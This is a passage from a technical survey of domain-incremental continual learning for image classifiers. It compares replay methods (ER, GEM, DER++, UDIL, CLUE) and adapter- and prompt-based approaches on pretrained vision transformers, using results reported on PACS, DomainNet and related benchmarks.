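| Lower learning rate | None, or more epochs | Accuracy right after each new domain drops |
| Muon | About 9% more time | Adam at a lower learning rate matches it |
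| L2 or EWC | 85 MB and 13% more time for EWC | The penalty stays a tiny fraction of the loss, or raising λ lowers accuracy on the new domain without helping the old ones |
| Meta-DR | Several times the compute | It only matches randomization with the same transformations, or the recall loss barely differs from the ordinary loss, which means α is too small |
| FOGO | About 31% more time | Forgetting falls but final accuracy does not rise, because the network learns each new domain less well |

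Most of these signs show up only if the experimenter records the accuracy on each domain straight after training on it.

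## Storing or generating old images for replay

Replay mixes a few old images, either stored or generated, into every later training step. With 100 stored images from each earlier PACS domain, the simplest version closes about two thirds of the gap between naive fine-tuning and joint training.

### One training step of experience replay

At every step, experience replay (ER) draws one batch from the current domain and one from memory, and lowers the sum of their classification losses:

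L(θ) = L_current(θ) + w · L_memory(θ)

On PACS, Nguyen and colleagues draw 32 stored images per step and set w to 1.

The memory loss protects old domains in the same way as joint training. If g is the gradient for the old domain, h is the gradient for the current one, and w multiplies the memory loss, a small step raises the old loss only if ⟨g, h⟩ < −w‖g‖². In the earlier two-weight example, with g = (1, 0.5) and h = (−1, 1), any w above 0.4 keeps the sketch loss from rising. This assumes that the stored images give the same gradient as the whole domain, which becomes less true as the model memorizes them.

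By the photo stage, sketches, cartoons and paintings share the memory batch. If the loss on that batch has weight w = 1, each of these domains counts a third as much as photos. To match a final average that counts all four domains equally, w would have to be 3. Values between 1 and 3 are worth trying at that stage, although a larger w also speeds up memorization of the stored images.

### GEM: stored images as a check on the update

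Gradient episodic memory (GEM), the method Lopez-Paz and Ranzato proposed in 2017, never adds the old images' gradient to the update. At each step it computes the current gradient h and, for every earlier domain k, the gradient gₖ of the loss on that domain's stored images. If ⟨h, gₖ⟩ ≥ 0 for every k, a small step does the stored images no harm, and GEM takes it unchanged. Otherwise it uses the closest vector that passes every check:

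minimize ½‖h̃ − h‖² subject to ⟨h̃, gₖ⟩ ≥ 0 for every earlier domain k

In the two-weight example this gives h̃ = (−0.6, 1.2), the same result as orthogonal gradient descent (OGD). The two methods give different results when the gradients have a positive dot product. If the photo gradient were (1, 1), OGD would still remove the shared direction and leave (−0.2, 0.4). GEM would leave (1, 1) unchanged, and the step would help both domains.

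### PACS results with 100 to 300 stored images per domain

Volpi and colleagues ran each method five times in their usual domain order, sketches first and photos last. The means over domains are calculated from their figures.

| Method | Stored per earlier domain | Sketches | Cartoons | Paintings | Photos | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive fine-tuning | 0 | 73.0% | 71.4% | 78.3% | 98.8% | 80.4% |
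| GEM | 100 | 81.6% | 85.4% | 82.4% | 97.4% | 86.7% |
| GEM | 300 | 82.3% | 85.6% | 81.6% | 96.9% | 86.6% |
| ER | 100 | 88.1% | 85.0% | 84.1% | 98.5% | 88.9% |
| ER | 200 | 89.5% | 85.7% | 84.7% | 98.6% | 89.6% |
| ER | 300 | 90.1% | 86.5% | 85.0% | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| ER and randomization | 100 | 90.9% | 85.1% | 87.2% | 98.7% | 90.5% |
| ER and Meta-DR | 100 | 91.5% | 87.2% | 87.6% | 98.4% | 91.2% |
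| ER and Meta-DR | 300 | 92.4% | 88.1% | 88.5% | 98.7% | 91.9% |
| Joint training | All | 93.6% | 90.7% | 88.4% | 98.8% | 92.9% |

Experience replay (ER) with 100 stored images per domain raised accuracy on cartoons by 13.6 points, while randomization alone raised it by 3.6. The gap was smaller on sketches, where ER gained 15.1 points and randomization gained 11.3. Adding randomization to ER raised accuracy by about 1.6 points on average, more than the 1.1 points gained by tripling the memory.

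Meta-DR, which rehearses a simulated next domain, added another 0.7 to 0.8 points over randomization at every memory size. The gains are small but consistent, so the evidence for Meta-DR is stronger here than it was without replay.

GEM matched ER on cartoons but finished 6.5 points behind on sketches and about a point behind on photos, and a larger memory did not help it. One likely reason is that GEM is designed only to prevent the loss on earlier domains from rising, whereas ER keeps training to reduce it. When that loss rises anyway, because update steps are finite or the stored images are unrepresentative, GEM tends not to bring it back down.

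Replay also makes the result less dependent on domain order. On the digit sets, naive fine-tuning scored 8.3 points higher on average in one order than in the reverse. With ER and 100 images per domain, the difference shrank to 1.3 points (88.6% versus 87.3%).

### DER++: storing the old model's outputs

DER++ (dark experience replay, in its extended version) stores each image with its label and the seven raw class scores that the model gave it at the time. Its loss has three terms:

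L(θ) = L_current(θ) + a · ‖f(x′; θ) − z′‖² + b · L_label(x″, y″; θ)

Here x′ is a stored image, z′ is its stored scores, and f(x′; θ) is the model's current scores for it. The last term is ordinary replay on another sample drawn from memory. Nguyen and colleagues set a to 0.1 and b to 0.5.

Stored scores carry more information than a label, for example that a particular sketched dog looked somewhat like a horse and nothing like a guitar. The score term also responds to forgetting earlier than the label term does. Suppose a sketched dog's score was 5 above that of the only close competing class and has dropped by 2. The model still gives "dog" a probability of 95%, so the label term pushes the dog score back with a strength of only about 0.02, while the score term pushes with 2 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.4. Some implementations average the squared differences over the seven classes, which reduces this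 to about 0.06, so a good value of a in one codebase may be poor in another.

Nguyen and colleagues ran ER and DER++ with a total buffer of 100 images, over three domain orders and two seeds. Each cell shows final average accuracy and, in brackets, average forgetting in points.

| Optimizer | No replay | ER | DER++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 83.3% (15.5) | 87.5% (9.8) | 92.2% (4.5) |
| Muon | 87.8% (9.4) | 89.2% (7.6) | 92.9% (3.1) |
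| FOGO | 87.9% (6.8) | 90.2% (4.2) | 92.9% (2.6) |

With the same images, DER++ beat ER by 4.7 points under Adam, well above the spreads of about 1.1 points. Adding back the accuracy lost to forgetting gives best accuracies of about 95.6% for DER++ and 94.9% for ER, so storing the scores did not make it harder to learn new domains.

A better optimizer helps less when the replay method is stronger. FOGO, which steers updates away from directions that mattered for earlier domains, gains 4.6 points over Adam without replay, 2.7 with ER and 0.7 with DER++. The last gain is smaller than the spread between runs. FOGO still lowers forgetting under DER++ from 4.5 to 2.6 points, but part of that drop reflects slightly lower initial accuracy. Someone who can store 100 images should therefore store the model's output scores with them before changing the optimizer.

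Replay cost little time in these runs. ER took 8.2 minutes and DER++ 8.4, compared with 7.5 for naive fine-tuning.

### UDIL: how much to trust each source of evidence

ER uses stored labels, DER++ uses both labels and old outputs, and LwF uses only the old model's outputs for current images. Shi and Wang (2023), in *A Unified Approach to Domain Incremental Learning with Memory*, treat all three as different ways to estimate the model's unknown error on an old domain.

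Write H for the model saved before the current domain t, and h for the model in training. Let eᵢ(h) be the error of h on domain i, and eᵢ(h, H) the share of that domain's images on which h and H disagree. There are three ways to estimate eᵢ(h) for an old domain:

- **From stored labels.** Count the mistakes of h on the stored images. With few images, the count is noisy.
- **From old outputs on stored images.** If h is wrong on an image, either it disagrees with H or H was wrong too, so eᵢ(h) ≤ eᵢ(h, H) + eᵢ(H). Estimating the disagreement still depends on the few stored images.
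- **From old outputs on current images.** Here eᵢ(h) ≤ eₜ(h, H) + ½d(i, t) + eᵢ(H), where d(i, t) measures how far apart the two domains are and is at most 2. Current images are plentiful, but the bound is useful only if the domains are similar.

Shi and Wang combine the three with weights γᵢ, αᵢ and βᵢ, in the order of the list, which sum to 1 for each old domain. They show that existing methods correspond to fixed choices:

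| Method | Stored labels (γ) | Old outputs on stored images (α) | Old outputs on current images (β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ER | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| DER++ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| iCaRL | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| LwF | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| BiC, at the fourth domain | 3/7 | 1/7 | 3/7 |

The combined bound also contains a term for sampling noise:

C · √[ (1 + Σβᵢ)² / Nₜ + Σ (αᵢ + γᵢ)² / Mᵢ ]

where Nₜ is the number of current images, Mᵢ the number stored from domain i, and C a constant. In the photo stage on PACS, with 1,336 training photos and 33 stored images from each earlier domain, the square root is 0.30 for ER and 0.11 for LwF. Sampling noise therefore favors LwF, while the distance between domains counts against it.

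Their method, Unified Domain Incremental Learning (UDIL), learns the weights during training. All of them start at 1/3. Each step draws a batch from every domain and then makes three updates:

1. A small discriminator network learns to tell from the features which domain an image came from.
2. The weights α, β and γ move in the direction that lowers the estimated bound.
3. The classifier trains on the weighted losses, and the backbone also learns to produce features that fool the discriminator, which brings the domains closer together.

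Shi and Wang tested UDIL without pretrained weights. They used 20 domains of digits with shuffled pixels, 20 domains of gradually rotated digits, and the 11 recording sessions of CORe50 with a fifth of the images held out. The memory held 400 images for the digits and 500 for CORe50.

| Method | Shuffled digits | Rotated digits | CORe50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive fine-tuning | 70.1% | 47.8% | 31.8% |
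| LwF | 73.5% | 54.7% | 31.7% |
| GEM | 89.1% | 76.6% | 37.7% |
| ER | 88.3% | 76.8% | 66.6% |
| DER++ | 93.0% | 84.3% | 78.6% |
| UDIL | 92.7% | 86.6% | 82.1% |
| Joint training | 96.4% | 97.2% | 99.1% |

UDIL had the best results on rotated digits and CORe50. Its β weights were high on rotated digits, where neighbouring domains are similar. On shuffled digits, where the domains have no useful relation, DER++ beat UDIL by 0.3 points. Shi and Wang prove that the learned weights bound the error at least as tightly as any fixed weights, but a tighter bound does not guarantee a lower error. The proof also assumes two classes and randomly drawn stored images, and in practice C has to be tuned.

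Shi and Wang did not test UDIL on PACS. A network can distinguish sketches from photos almost perfectly, so d would be close to its maximum and current images would get little weight in the bound, at least until the backbone had aligned the domains. UDIL might then be close to DER++, while also needing a second network and a batch from every old domain at each step.

### CLUE on PACS

Distillation, training one model to match another's outputs, works better on PACS than the bound would suggest. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *CLUE*, add two terms to the classification loss on current images:

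L = L_current + λ₁ L_net + λ₂ L_data

L_net penalizes the model when its outputs on current images differ from those of the previous model, as in LwF. L_data is the squared distance between the current and stored scores of the memory images, as in DER++ but without the label term. In the notation of Shi and Wang, CLUE uses α and β and sets γ to zero. For PACS, Cai and colleagues chose λ₁ = 0.2 and λ₂ = 0.1 by grid search and gave each earlier domain an equal share of the memory. They trained on sketches, cartoons, paintings, and photos, in that order.

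| Method | Final average accuracy | Relative forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Naive fine-tuning | 66.9 ± 1.8% | 38.2% |
| EWC | 69.8 ± 2.8% | 34.6% |
| LwF | 84.0 ± 0.8% | 13.6% |
| ER | 87.3 ± 0.6% | 9.4% |
| DER++ | 88.7 ± 0.3% | 4.0% |
| L_net only | 88.0% | 3.8% |
| L_data only | 88.3% | 6.0% |
| CLUE | 90.2 ± 0.8% | 1.3% |
| Joint training | 88.3 ± 1.7% | – |

The forgetting column is not comparable with earlier figures. Cai and colleagues divide each domain's drop in accuracy by its accuracy right after training on that domain, then average over all four domains, including the last, which can't show a drop because no training follows it. The made-up matrix from the section on measures would score 10.3% this way, compared with 13.3 points by the standard definition.

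The most surprising result is the 88.0% for L_net alone, which matches ER without storing any images. It is also four points above LwF, although the two methods are nearly the same. The simplest explanation is that Cai and colleagues tuned λ₁ for PACS and gave LwF a less suitable setting. This could also explain part of CLUE's lead over the other baselines.

CLUE outperformed joint training. Cai and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training one network on very different domains at once. A weak joint baseline is at least as likely an explanation, since Volpi and colleagues reached 92.9% with joint training under another protocol. The naive baseline is also low. Cai and colleagues kept the learning rate at 0.01 throughout, while Volpi and colleagues cut it to a tenth after the first domain. A higher rate causes more forgetting, which gives a method more room to improve on the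 baseline.

The test set is the last 10% of each domain's images, or 170 images in the photo domain. In a copy sorted by class, those 170 photos all show people, so anyone reusing this split should shuffle the files first.

### How much memory a buffer takes

Nguyen and colleagues list 57.4 MB for 100 images, based on four bytes per colour value. Using one byte per value would reduce this to 14.4 MB, and compressed image files would be smaller still.

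The pixel format affects how replay compares with other methods on memory. Nguyen and colleagues note that FOGO without replay slightly beat ER with Adam (87.9% against 87.5%) while storing 0.55 MB instead of 57.4 MB. With one-byte pixels, FOGO's memory advantage falls from about 100-fold to 26-fold. The 85.3 MB they list for EWC would hold nearly 600 images in this format. DER++ also stores seven four-byte scores per image, which adds only 2,800 bytes for 100 images.

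A replay buffer that stores a fixed number of images per domain grows with every new domain, while one with a fixed total size keeps fewer images from each. The largest buffer Volpi and colleagues use holds 900 images by the photo stage, which take up about 129 MB at one byte per channel value.

PACS is small enough to store in full, since the training portion of an 80/20 split takes about 1.2 GB uncompressed. A small replay buffer on this dataset therefore only simulates a storage limit that would be real on a phone or with years of video.

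### Dividing the buffer among unequal domains

Reservoir sampling, a common way to fill a buffer, gives every image seen so far the same chance of being kept. It works without marked domain boundaries, but larger domains take up more of the buffer. After training on the PACS sketches, cartoons and paintings, a buffer of 100 images would hold about 47, 28 and 25 of them respectively, rather than 33 each. Equal shares are the natural choice if the final score counts domains equally. A hospital that weights its score by scan volume might prefer proportional shares.

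*Towards Modality-Agnostic Continual Domain-Incremental Brain Lesion Segmentation* (2026) divides its replay memory roughly equally among brain-scan datasets so that larger ones don't dominate. It ranks the scans in each dataset and, when a new dataset arrives, removes the lowest-ranked scans from the older datasets' shares, whereas CLUE chooses what to remove at random.

Class balance within a share also matters. PACS has only about 80 houses among its 3,929 sketches, so a random draw of 100 sketches contains two houses on average, and about one draw in eight contains none. With 33 sketches, the chance of storing no house is about one half. Drawing equally from each class avoids this and gives four or five images per class in a share of 33. The bound of Shi and Wang assumes a random draw, so balanced selection violates that assumption, but a missing class is probably the bigger problem on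 PACS.

### How overfitting to the buffer shows

With a small buffer, the model trains on the same stored images many times. In the protocol of Nguyen and colleagues, the photo stage lasts about 630 steps. With 32 stored images per step, the model trains on each of the 100 stored images about 200 times, compared with 15 times for each photo. The sketch stage is longer, so each stored image is used about 475 times.

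Once the model has memorized the stored images, their loss is near zero, and so is the gradient that protects the old domains. The loss on other images from those domains can then rise without correction. The clearest sign is higher accuracy on old training images in the buffer than on those outside it. If accuracy is 100% on the 33 stored sketches and 80% on a few hundred training sketches set aside for measurement, the model has fit the stored images rather than the sketch domain as a whole. Another sign is that test accuracy on an old domain keeps falling while the replay loss stays flat.

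Randomly altering the stored images at each draw is the remedy that adds the least overhead. It may explain part of the gain from combining ER with randomization, although Volpi and colleagues did not test this separately. DER++ needs more care because its stored scores belong to one version of an image and may not suit a heavily recoloured copy. When Cai and colleagues shrank the memory from 200 images to 20 on the digit sets, CLUE stayed near 80% accuracy, while the other replay methods lost considerably more.

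### When nobody may keep old images

Privacy rules, expiring data licences and small devices can rule out storing old images. The 2026 DCASE audio challenge also bans reusing recordings from earlier stages. Without stored images, distillation on current images is the obvious starting point, since it needs only a copy of the previous model and reached 84% to 88% on PACS in tests by Cai and colleagues. The other option is to replay generated images.

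The only PACS test of generated replay comes from federated learning, in which many clients train on their own data and send only model weights to a server that averages them. In *Using Diffusion Models as Generative Replay in Continual Federated Learning*, ten clients learned sketches, cartoons, paintings and photos in turn. Each client trained its own diffusion model, which turned random noise into images of a specified class and domain, and never shared it. At the next stage, the client trained both its classifier and its diffusion model on equal numbers of real and generated images.

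| Method, all with federated averaging | Final accuracy on PACS |
|---|---|
| No protection | 30.0% |
| LwF | 34.6% |
| EWC | 38.0% |
| Replay from a generative adversarial network | 40.6% |
| Replay from a diffusion model | 48.0% |

All the scores are low because the classifier is a small network with two convolutional layers and each client has little data, from about 312 sketches to 131 photos. The study has no baseline with stored real images, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy drops when generated images replace real ones.

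Training and running the generator takes most of the time in generated replay. On MNIST, a client needed about half a second to train its classifier once, 180 seconds to train the diffusion model and 200 seconds to generate images. The classifier trains 20 times per domain and the generator once, so generated replay takes roughly 38 times as long as classifier training. On PACS, the generator trained for 1,000 epochs instead of 100. The generator also has to be stored, and one with ten million four-byte weights would take up more space than 250 images stored at one byte per value. Generated replay therefore addresses privacy rather than memory, and the privacy gain still needs checking because diffusion models can reproduce individual training images.

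Errors also build up over the stages. By the photo stage, the generator has learned sketches only from the output of an earlier generator, which also learned them from generated sketches. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that this kind of replay can degrade a diffusion model over successive tasks. One remedy is generative distillation, which trains the new generator to match the old one's noise predictions at every step in turning noise into an image.

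Starting from a large pretrained generator avoids much of this drift. *DR.WILSS* (2026), a method for labelling pixels as new classes arrive, uses Stable Diffusion and trains a separate LoRA, a small add-on to the frozen generator, at each stage. It then checks each generated image by comparing the classes the current model predicts in it with those in the prompt. On PACS, this would mean training one LoRA per domain and using prompts such as "a sketch of a horse". Generated sketches should be checked with the classifier saved right after the sketch stage, because a model that has begun to forget sketches would reject good ones.

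A trained classifier can also supply replay images without a generator. The DCASE challenge entry *Domain-Incremental Audio Classification Using Domain-Specific Experts and Prototype Classifier* (Park, Lim and colleagues, 2026) uses DeepInversion, which starts from random input and adjusts it until the frozen old model assigns the desired class and the model's activations match its stored batch-normalization statistics.

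The evidence for replaying synthetic samples is weak so far. Two of the systems differ only in whether one component trained with these samples, and the system that used them scored 76.8%, against 77.3% for the other. However, those tests left out the first domain, which the samples were meant to preserve. Park and colleagues found that adding another model trained only on the latest domain helped more, by about three points.

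DeepInversion also depends on batch-normalization statistics that describe the old domain. In the PACS protocol of Nguyen and colleagues, these running averages stay frozen at their ImageNet values, so DeepInversion would make its synthetic sketches look more like photos. Vision transformers usually have no such averages to match.

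## Starting from a large pretrained model

The replay experiments on PACS continued training the whole network on each new domain. Since about 2022, most work on domain-incremental learning has instead frozen the weights of a larger pretrained network and trained only small add-ons.

The usual choice is ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with about 86 million weights. It cuts an image into 196 square patches and turns each patch into a token, a list of 768 numbers. The tokens then pass through 12 blocks, which combine information across tokens. An extra class token accumulates a summary of the image, and its final value serves as the image's features.

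Training on new domains cannot overwrite frozen pretrained weights, and the features they produce are already useful. Zhou and colleagues' SimpleCIL baseline, which classifies images by comparing features from the frozen model with class averages, scored 44.1% on DomainNet, while naive fine-tuning ended below 39%.

Three kinds of add-on are common. A prompt is a few trainable tokens that the network processes alongside the patches. It changes which information the frozen blocks combine, but not the operations they perform. An adapter is a small trainable layer that adds a correction to the tokens after a block. LoRA adds the product of two thin trainable matrices to a frozen weight matrix.

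Freezing the backbone does not stop the add-ons from forgetting. CODA-Prompt trains one pool of prompts and one classifier on every domain in turn. *Inherited Adapter Experts for Replay-Free Domain-Incremental Learning* (Oh, Kong and Shin, 2026) reports that its accuracy on each DomainNet domain averaged 71.3% right after training on that domain and 50.6% at the end of the sequence. On Quick Draw doodles, it fell from 68.4% to 21.2%. Five other methods that share one set of prompts finished no higher. But on Office-Home, all six finished at 86–87%, about the same as methods that keep separate add-ons. Sharing seems to do serious harm only when the domains are as different as photos and doodles.

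### S-Prompts: one prompt and one classifier per domain

S-Prompts, published in 2022, gives each domain its own add-on and never changes it again. The image-only version, S-iPrompt, works like this:

1. For a new domain, create a new prompt of a few tokens and a new classifier.
2. Insert the prompt between the class token and the patch tokens, and train only the prompt and the classifier on the new domain's images.
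3. Freeze both and store them.
4. Pass the same images through the frozen network without any prompt, group their features into clusters, and store the cluster centres.
5. At test time, pass the image through the network without a prompt and find the nearest stored centre. The domain that centre came from is the guess.
6. Pass the image through again with that domain's prompt, and let that domain's classifier predict the class.

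S-iPrompt learns a separate prompt for each domain, so training on photos doesn't change the sketch prompt. Accuracy on sketches can still fall, because the method chooses a prompt by finding the nearest domain centre, and each new domain adds centres that may be closer to some sketches than the sketch centres are. *Boosting Domain Incremental Learning* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports that S-iPrompt's forgetting on DomainNet was 2.9 points when it had to predict the domain and zero when it was given the true domain.

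On PACS, storing a prompt of eight tokens, a seven-class classifier and five cluster centres would take 20 × 768 = 15,360 numbers per domain. At four bytes each, that is 61 KB, less than half the size of one uncompressed 224 × 224 image. However, every test image needs a second pass through the network, which roughly doubles the computation.

### The cost of choosing the wrong add-on

Let p be the share of test images that get the right add-on, a the accuracy with the right one and b the accuracy with a wrong one. Final accuracy is then

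p × a + (1 − p) × b

Suppose that on PACS p is 90%, a is 94% and b is 54%. The sum is 0.9 × 94 + 0.1 × 54 = 90, so wrong choices lose 4 points. This loss is (1 − p)(a − b), so raising either p to 95% or b to 74% would halve it.

The formula assumes that misrouted images are no harder than the rest, which is only roughly true. The DomainNet results of Wang and colleagues still allow a rough estimate of b. They report each method's accuracy with its own way of choosing the domain, with their trained selector SOYO, and with true domain labels. PINA, like S-Prompts, trains an add-on for each domain, and PINA-D is a stronger variant. The last column gives the value of b calculated from the formula using each method's own choices.

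| Backbone and method | Own choice | With SOYO | True domain labels | Implied b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, S-iPrompt | 50.6% (80.4% chosen correctly) | 53.3% (85.4%) | 58.3% | 19% |
| ViT-B, PINA-D | 62.2% (80.6%) | 65.3% (85.4%) | 70.6% | 28% |
| CLIP, S-Prompts | 67.8% (84.1%) | 69.2% (88.2%) | 70.6% | 53% |
| CLIP, PINA-D | 73.3% (83.9%) | 74.7% (88.2%) | 76.9% | 55% |

Choosing the wrong add-on lowered accuracy by about 40 points with the ViT-B backbone and about 20 with CLIP. CLIP's frozen encoder probably recognises more of the classes in any style, so the wrong add-on does less damage. SOYO closed between a third and a half of the gap to true labels in all four rows.

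### Choosing the domain better

SOYO replaces the nearest-centre rule with a small trained classifier of domains. Its input combines the features from the last block with features from the middle of the network:

x_D = x₁₂ + g₁(x₆) + g₂(x₁₂)

Here x₆ and x₁₂ are the features after blocks 6 and 12, and g₁ and g₂ are small two-layer networks. A final linear layer scores the domains.

A selector trained only on the newest domain would learn to predict that domain for every image. To prevent this, SOYO replays features from old domains instead of images. It summarises each domain's features as a mixture of two Gaussian distributions and stores only their parameters. At the next stage, it draws synthetic features from every old mixture, as many as the new domain has images, and trains on the old and new features together.

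In the DomainNet ablation, the best untrained rule chose the right domain for 80.6% of images. A trained selector reached 82.8% using only the last block's features, and 85.4% with the middle block's features added. Middle layers keep more of the colour and texture that distinguish one style from another. *Language as an Anchor* also joins features from several layers, but it picks the domain whose average features are most similar to the image's, without training a selector.

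Oh and colleagues found that a selector may not need training at all if it measures distance properly. Theirs stores the mean feature μ of each domain and one covariance matrix Σ, which describes how features vary within a domain. It picks the domain that minimises the squared Mahalanobis distance

(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

where z is the image's frozen feature vector, scaled to length 1.

Dividing by the covariance helps because it makes an unusual object count less than an unusual style. Suppose each image is described by two numbers. The first mostly reflects the object and has a standard deviation of 3 within a domain, while the second mostly reflects drawing style and has a standard deviation of 0.5. An image that differs from the sketch mean by (3, 0) and from the photo mean by (0, 1) is closer to photos by ordinary distance. But its squared Mahalanobis distance is (3/3)² = 1 from sketches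 and (1/0.5)² = 4 from photos, so the selector picks sketches.

The Mahalanobis rule misrouted 11.9% of DomainNet images and 16.2% of Office-Home images. Comparing images with eight stored averages per domain by cosine similarity misrouted 19.5% on DomainNet and 36.4% on Office-Home. On DomainNet, SOYO's add-ons scored 70.2% with the Mahalanobis rule and 69.9% with its own trained selector. The Mahalanobis rule also beat the original selectors of SOYO and S-iPrompt on Office-Home and on the deepfake benchmark CDDB-Hard.

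With it, wrong choices lowered accuracy by at most 2.6 points on DomainNet and 1.2 on Office-Home for the four sets of add-ons that Oh and colleagues tested. The loss is small partly because the confused domains are similar. The most common mistake on DomainNet was sending a painting to the add-on for photos. The chosen add-on still classified 60.1% of misrouted images correctly, against 76.9% for the correct add-on. Multiplying this 16.8-point difference by the misrouting rate of 11.9% gives 2.0 points, close to the measured loss of 2.5 with all domains counted equally.

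On PACS, this points to paintings and photos as the likeliest confusion, and probably a cheap one.

### Inherited adapters

If choosing the domain lowers accuracy by under 3 points, more of the error comes from the add-ons. Even with true domain labels, the best add-ons in these tests misclassified 27% of DomainNet images. Oh and colleagues therefore focused on stronger add-ons in their method, Lamarck.

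Each Lamarck add-on has prompts in the first five blocks, an adapter after each of the last seven, and a two-layer classifier. The adapter changes a token u to

u + U · GELU(D · LN(u))

LN rescales the token, D compresses its 768 numbers to 32, GELU smoothly suppresses negative values, and U expands the result back to 768. The seven adapters add 2 × 32 × 768 × 7 ≈ 344,000 weights per domain.

The name refers to starting each new add-on as a copy of the previous domain's add-on, which already classifies the same classes, instead of from random values. This adds no weights or computation. The copy is then trained on the new domain and frozen. Copying is meant to raise b, because if a sketch goes to the photo add-on by mistake, that add-on started from weights that had already been trained on sketches.

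Inheritance raised b. On CDDB-Hard, add-ons with inheritance correctly classified 82.1% of images from domains earlier than their own, compared with 59.4% when every add-on started afresh. Guessing would get 50%. On Office-Home, accuracy on earlier domains was 80.9% with inheritance and 72.3% without it, and on DomainNet it was 37.8% and 30.9%.

How much inheritance improves final accuracy depends on the selector. With the Mahalanobis rule, inheritance added 0.1 to 0.6 points over independent add-ons on the three benchmarks. When Oh and colleagues fitted the same rule on only two images per domain, it made many more mistakes, and inheritance added 1.7 to 4.4 points. Copying the adapters as well as the prompts did not always help. On DomainNet, with the accurate selector, the version that started with new adapters scored 0.4 points higher.

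A control that skipped the selector and used the newest inherited add-on for every image scored 85.6% on Office-Home, 2.9 points below the full method. On DomainNet it scored 48.4%, 21 points below the full method.

### Sketches and doodles

DomainNet best shows how these methods handle drawings. The table gives accuracy by domain from Oh and colleagues' runs. CONEC-LoRA, another recent method, shares LoRA modules between domains in the first six blocks and keeps separate ones in the last six.

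| Method | Domain label at test time | Photos | Sketches | Doodles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-iPrompt | Given | 86.9% | 69.2% | 63.9% |
| Lamarck without adapters | Given | 87.2% | 71.0% | 64.1% |
| Lamarck | Given | 87.2% | 72.6% | 69.8% |
| SOYO | Given | 87.4% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| CONEC-LoRA | Withheld | 83.7% | 69.2% | 60.7% |
| Lamarck | Withheld | 85.0% | 69.5% | 69.8% |

All four sets of add-ons perform about equally well on photos, but on drawings the two methods with adapters do better than the two with prompts alone. Adding adapters to Lamarck changed its accuracy by less than 0.1 points on photos, but raised it by 1.6 points on sketches and 5.7 on doodles. This is probably because a network pretrained on photos already computes the features needed for photos, so a prompt only has to direct attention to them. Doodles probably require features the network does not compute, which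 can only be supplied by changing the tokens themselves.

Without the domain label, Lamarck's accuracy fell 3.2 points on sketches and did not fall on doodles. Lamarck learned sketches last, so it could not have forgotten them, and the whole loss comes from choosing the wrong add-on. Doodles look unlike anything else in DomainNet, and the selector chose the wrong add-on for only 0.1% of them. More such errors would have lowered accuracy sharply, because no other domain's add-on classified more than 17% of doodles correctly.

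PACS sketches are probably easier to identify as a domain than DomainNet sketches, and so more like DomainNet's doodles, because PACS has no other kind of line drawing to confuse them with. If so, sketches would be the easiest PACS domain to identify and would gain the most from adapters.

### DUCT: merging the fine-tuned networks

Storing an add-on for every domain makes the model grow and requires a guess at test time. DUCT, the method of Zhou and colleagues, ends with a single backbone for all domains and does train its weights. It fine-tunes a separate copy of the pretrained network on each domain, then adds the changes together:

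φ_merged = φ₀ + α · Σ simₖ · (φₖ − φ₀)

Here φ₀ is the pretrained weights, φₖ is the weights after fine-tuning on domain k, and α is a constant, 0.5 by default. The factor simₖ measures how similar the class averages on domain k are before and after fine-tuning.

For example, a weight might start at 1.0 and move to 1.4 when trained on sketches and, separately, to 0.8 when trained on photos. If both similarities are 0.9, the merged value is 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.9 × (0.4 − 0.2) = 1.09. Under naive fine-tuning, the photo stage would have started from 1.4 and moved the weight towards a value that suited photos. Merging keeps a share of both changes, although opposite changes partly cancel.

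The sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so every domain order produces the same merged backbone, apart from random variation in training. This may be why DUCT's final accuracy on Office-Home varied by only 0.06 points across five orders. One drawback is that the similarity factor gives the least weight to the domains that change the network's features most, which on PACS would probably be sketches.

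Merging leaves a mismatch, because each domain's classifier was trained on features from that domain's own network. For the newest domain, DUCT simply retrains the classifier on the merged features. It has no images left from older domains, so it estimates how their classifiers should change. Optimal transport, a method for matching two sets at the lowest total cost, pairs the new domain's classes with the old ones. The cost of a pair is the squared distance between their average features in the pretrained network. The matrix T of matches turns the new classifier W_new into an estimate of the old one, and DUCT blends the two:

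W_old ← (1 − α_W) · W_old + α_W · W_new T

With the default α_W = 0.5, the weights for a sketched horse become half old sketch weights and half a mixture of the new photo weights, mostly those for "horse".

On CDDB-Hard, frozen features with class averages finished at 63.4%. Merging the backbones raised this to 74.2%, adding the similarity factors to 76.8%, retraining the newest classifier to 80.3%, and adjusting the older classifiers to 82.4%.

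### Drift-adaptive preservation

*Drift-adaptive Representation Preservation for Domain-Incremental Learning* also keeps one model for all domains, but it freezes a DINOv2 backbone and trains only a small encoder and a small predictor on top.

The method uses the network's own attention to split each image's patches into two groups. Patches that the class token attends to strongly form the "target", which tends to show the object. The rest form the "context", which tends to carry background and style. The encoder maps both groups to new features, and the predictor learns to infer the target's features from the context's.

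After each domain, the method stores the average target and average context for each class. During later training, it passes the average contexts through the current encoder and predictor to measure drift, the distance of each class from its fixed reference.

A penalty then reduces the drift, with more weight on the class-domain pairs that have drifted most. The same drift measure also weights the domains in the final classifier, which compares an image with one average per class. Domains that have drifted more count for less in that average.

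For PACS, the stored averages would take 7 × 4 × 2 = 56 vectors, or 172 KB, about the size of one uncompressed image. Training on DomainNet used 3 GB of GPU memory, compared with 14 GB for DUCT.

The drift peaked at the doodle stage. Removing the penalty raised average forgetting on DomainNet from 4.1 to 14.5 points and lowered final accuracy from 61.8% to 58.2%, so the penalty helps. The evidence for weighting the penalty by drift is weaker. In the ablation, final accuracy was 58.3% with equal weights and 61.8% with drift weights, but both runs used a penalty strength of 300. An equal-weight run at a strength of 100 in the paper's grid of settings reached 61.5%, with 9.9 points of forgetting.

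Adding the accuracy lost to forgetting back to the final accuracy gives a mean best accuracy of about 69.7% for that run and 65.2% for the drift-weighted one. Drift weighting therefore reduced forgetting mostly by making the model learn each domain less well initially, and the two runs ended with about the same accuracy.

### Results under three protocols

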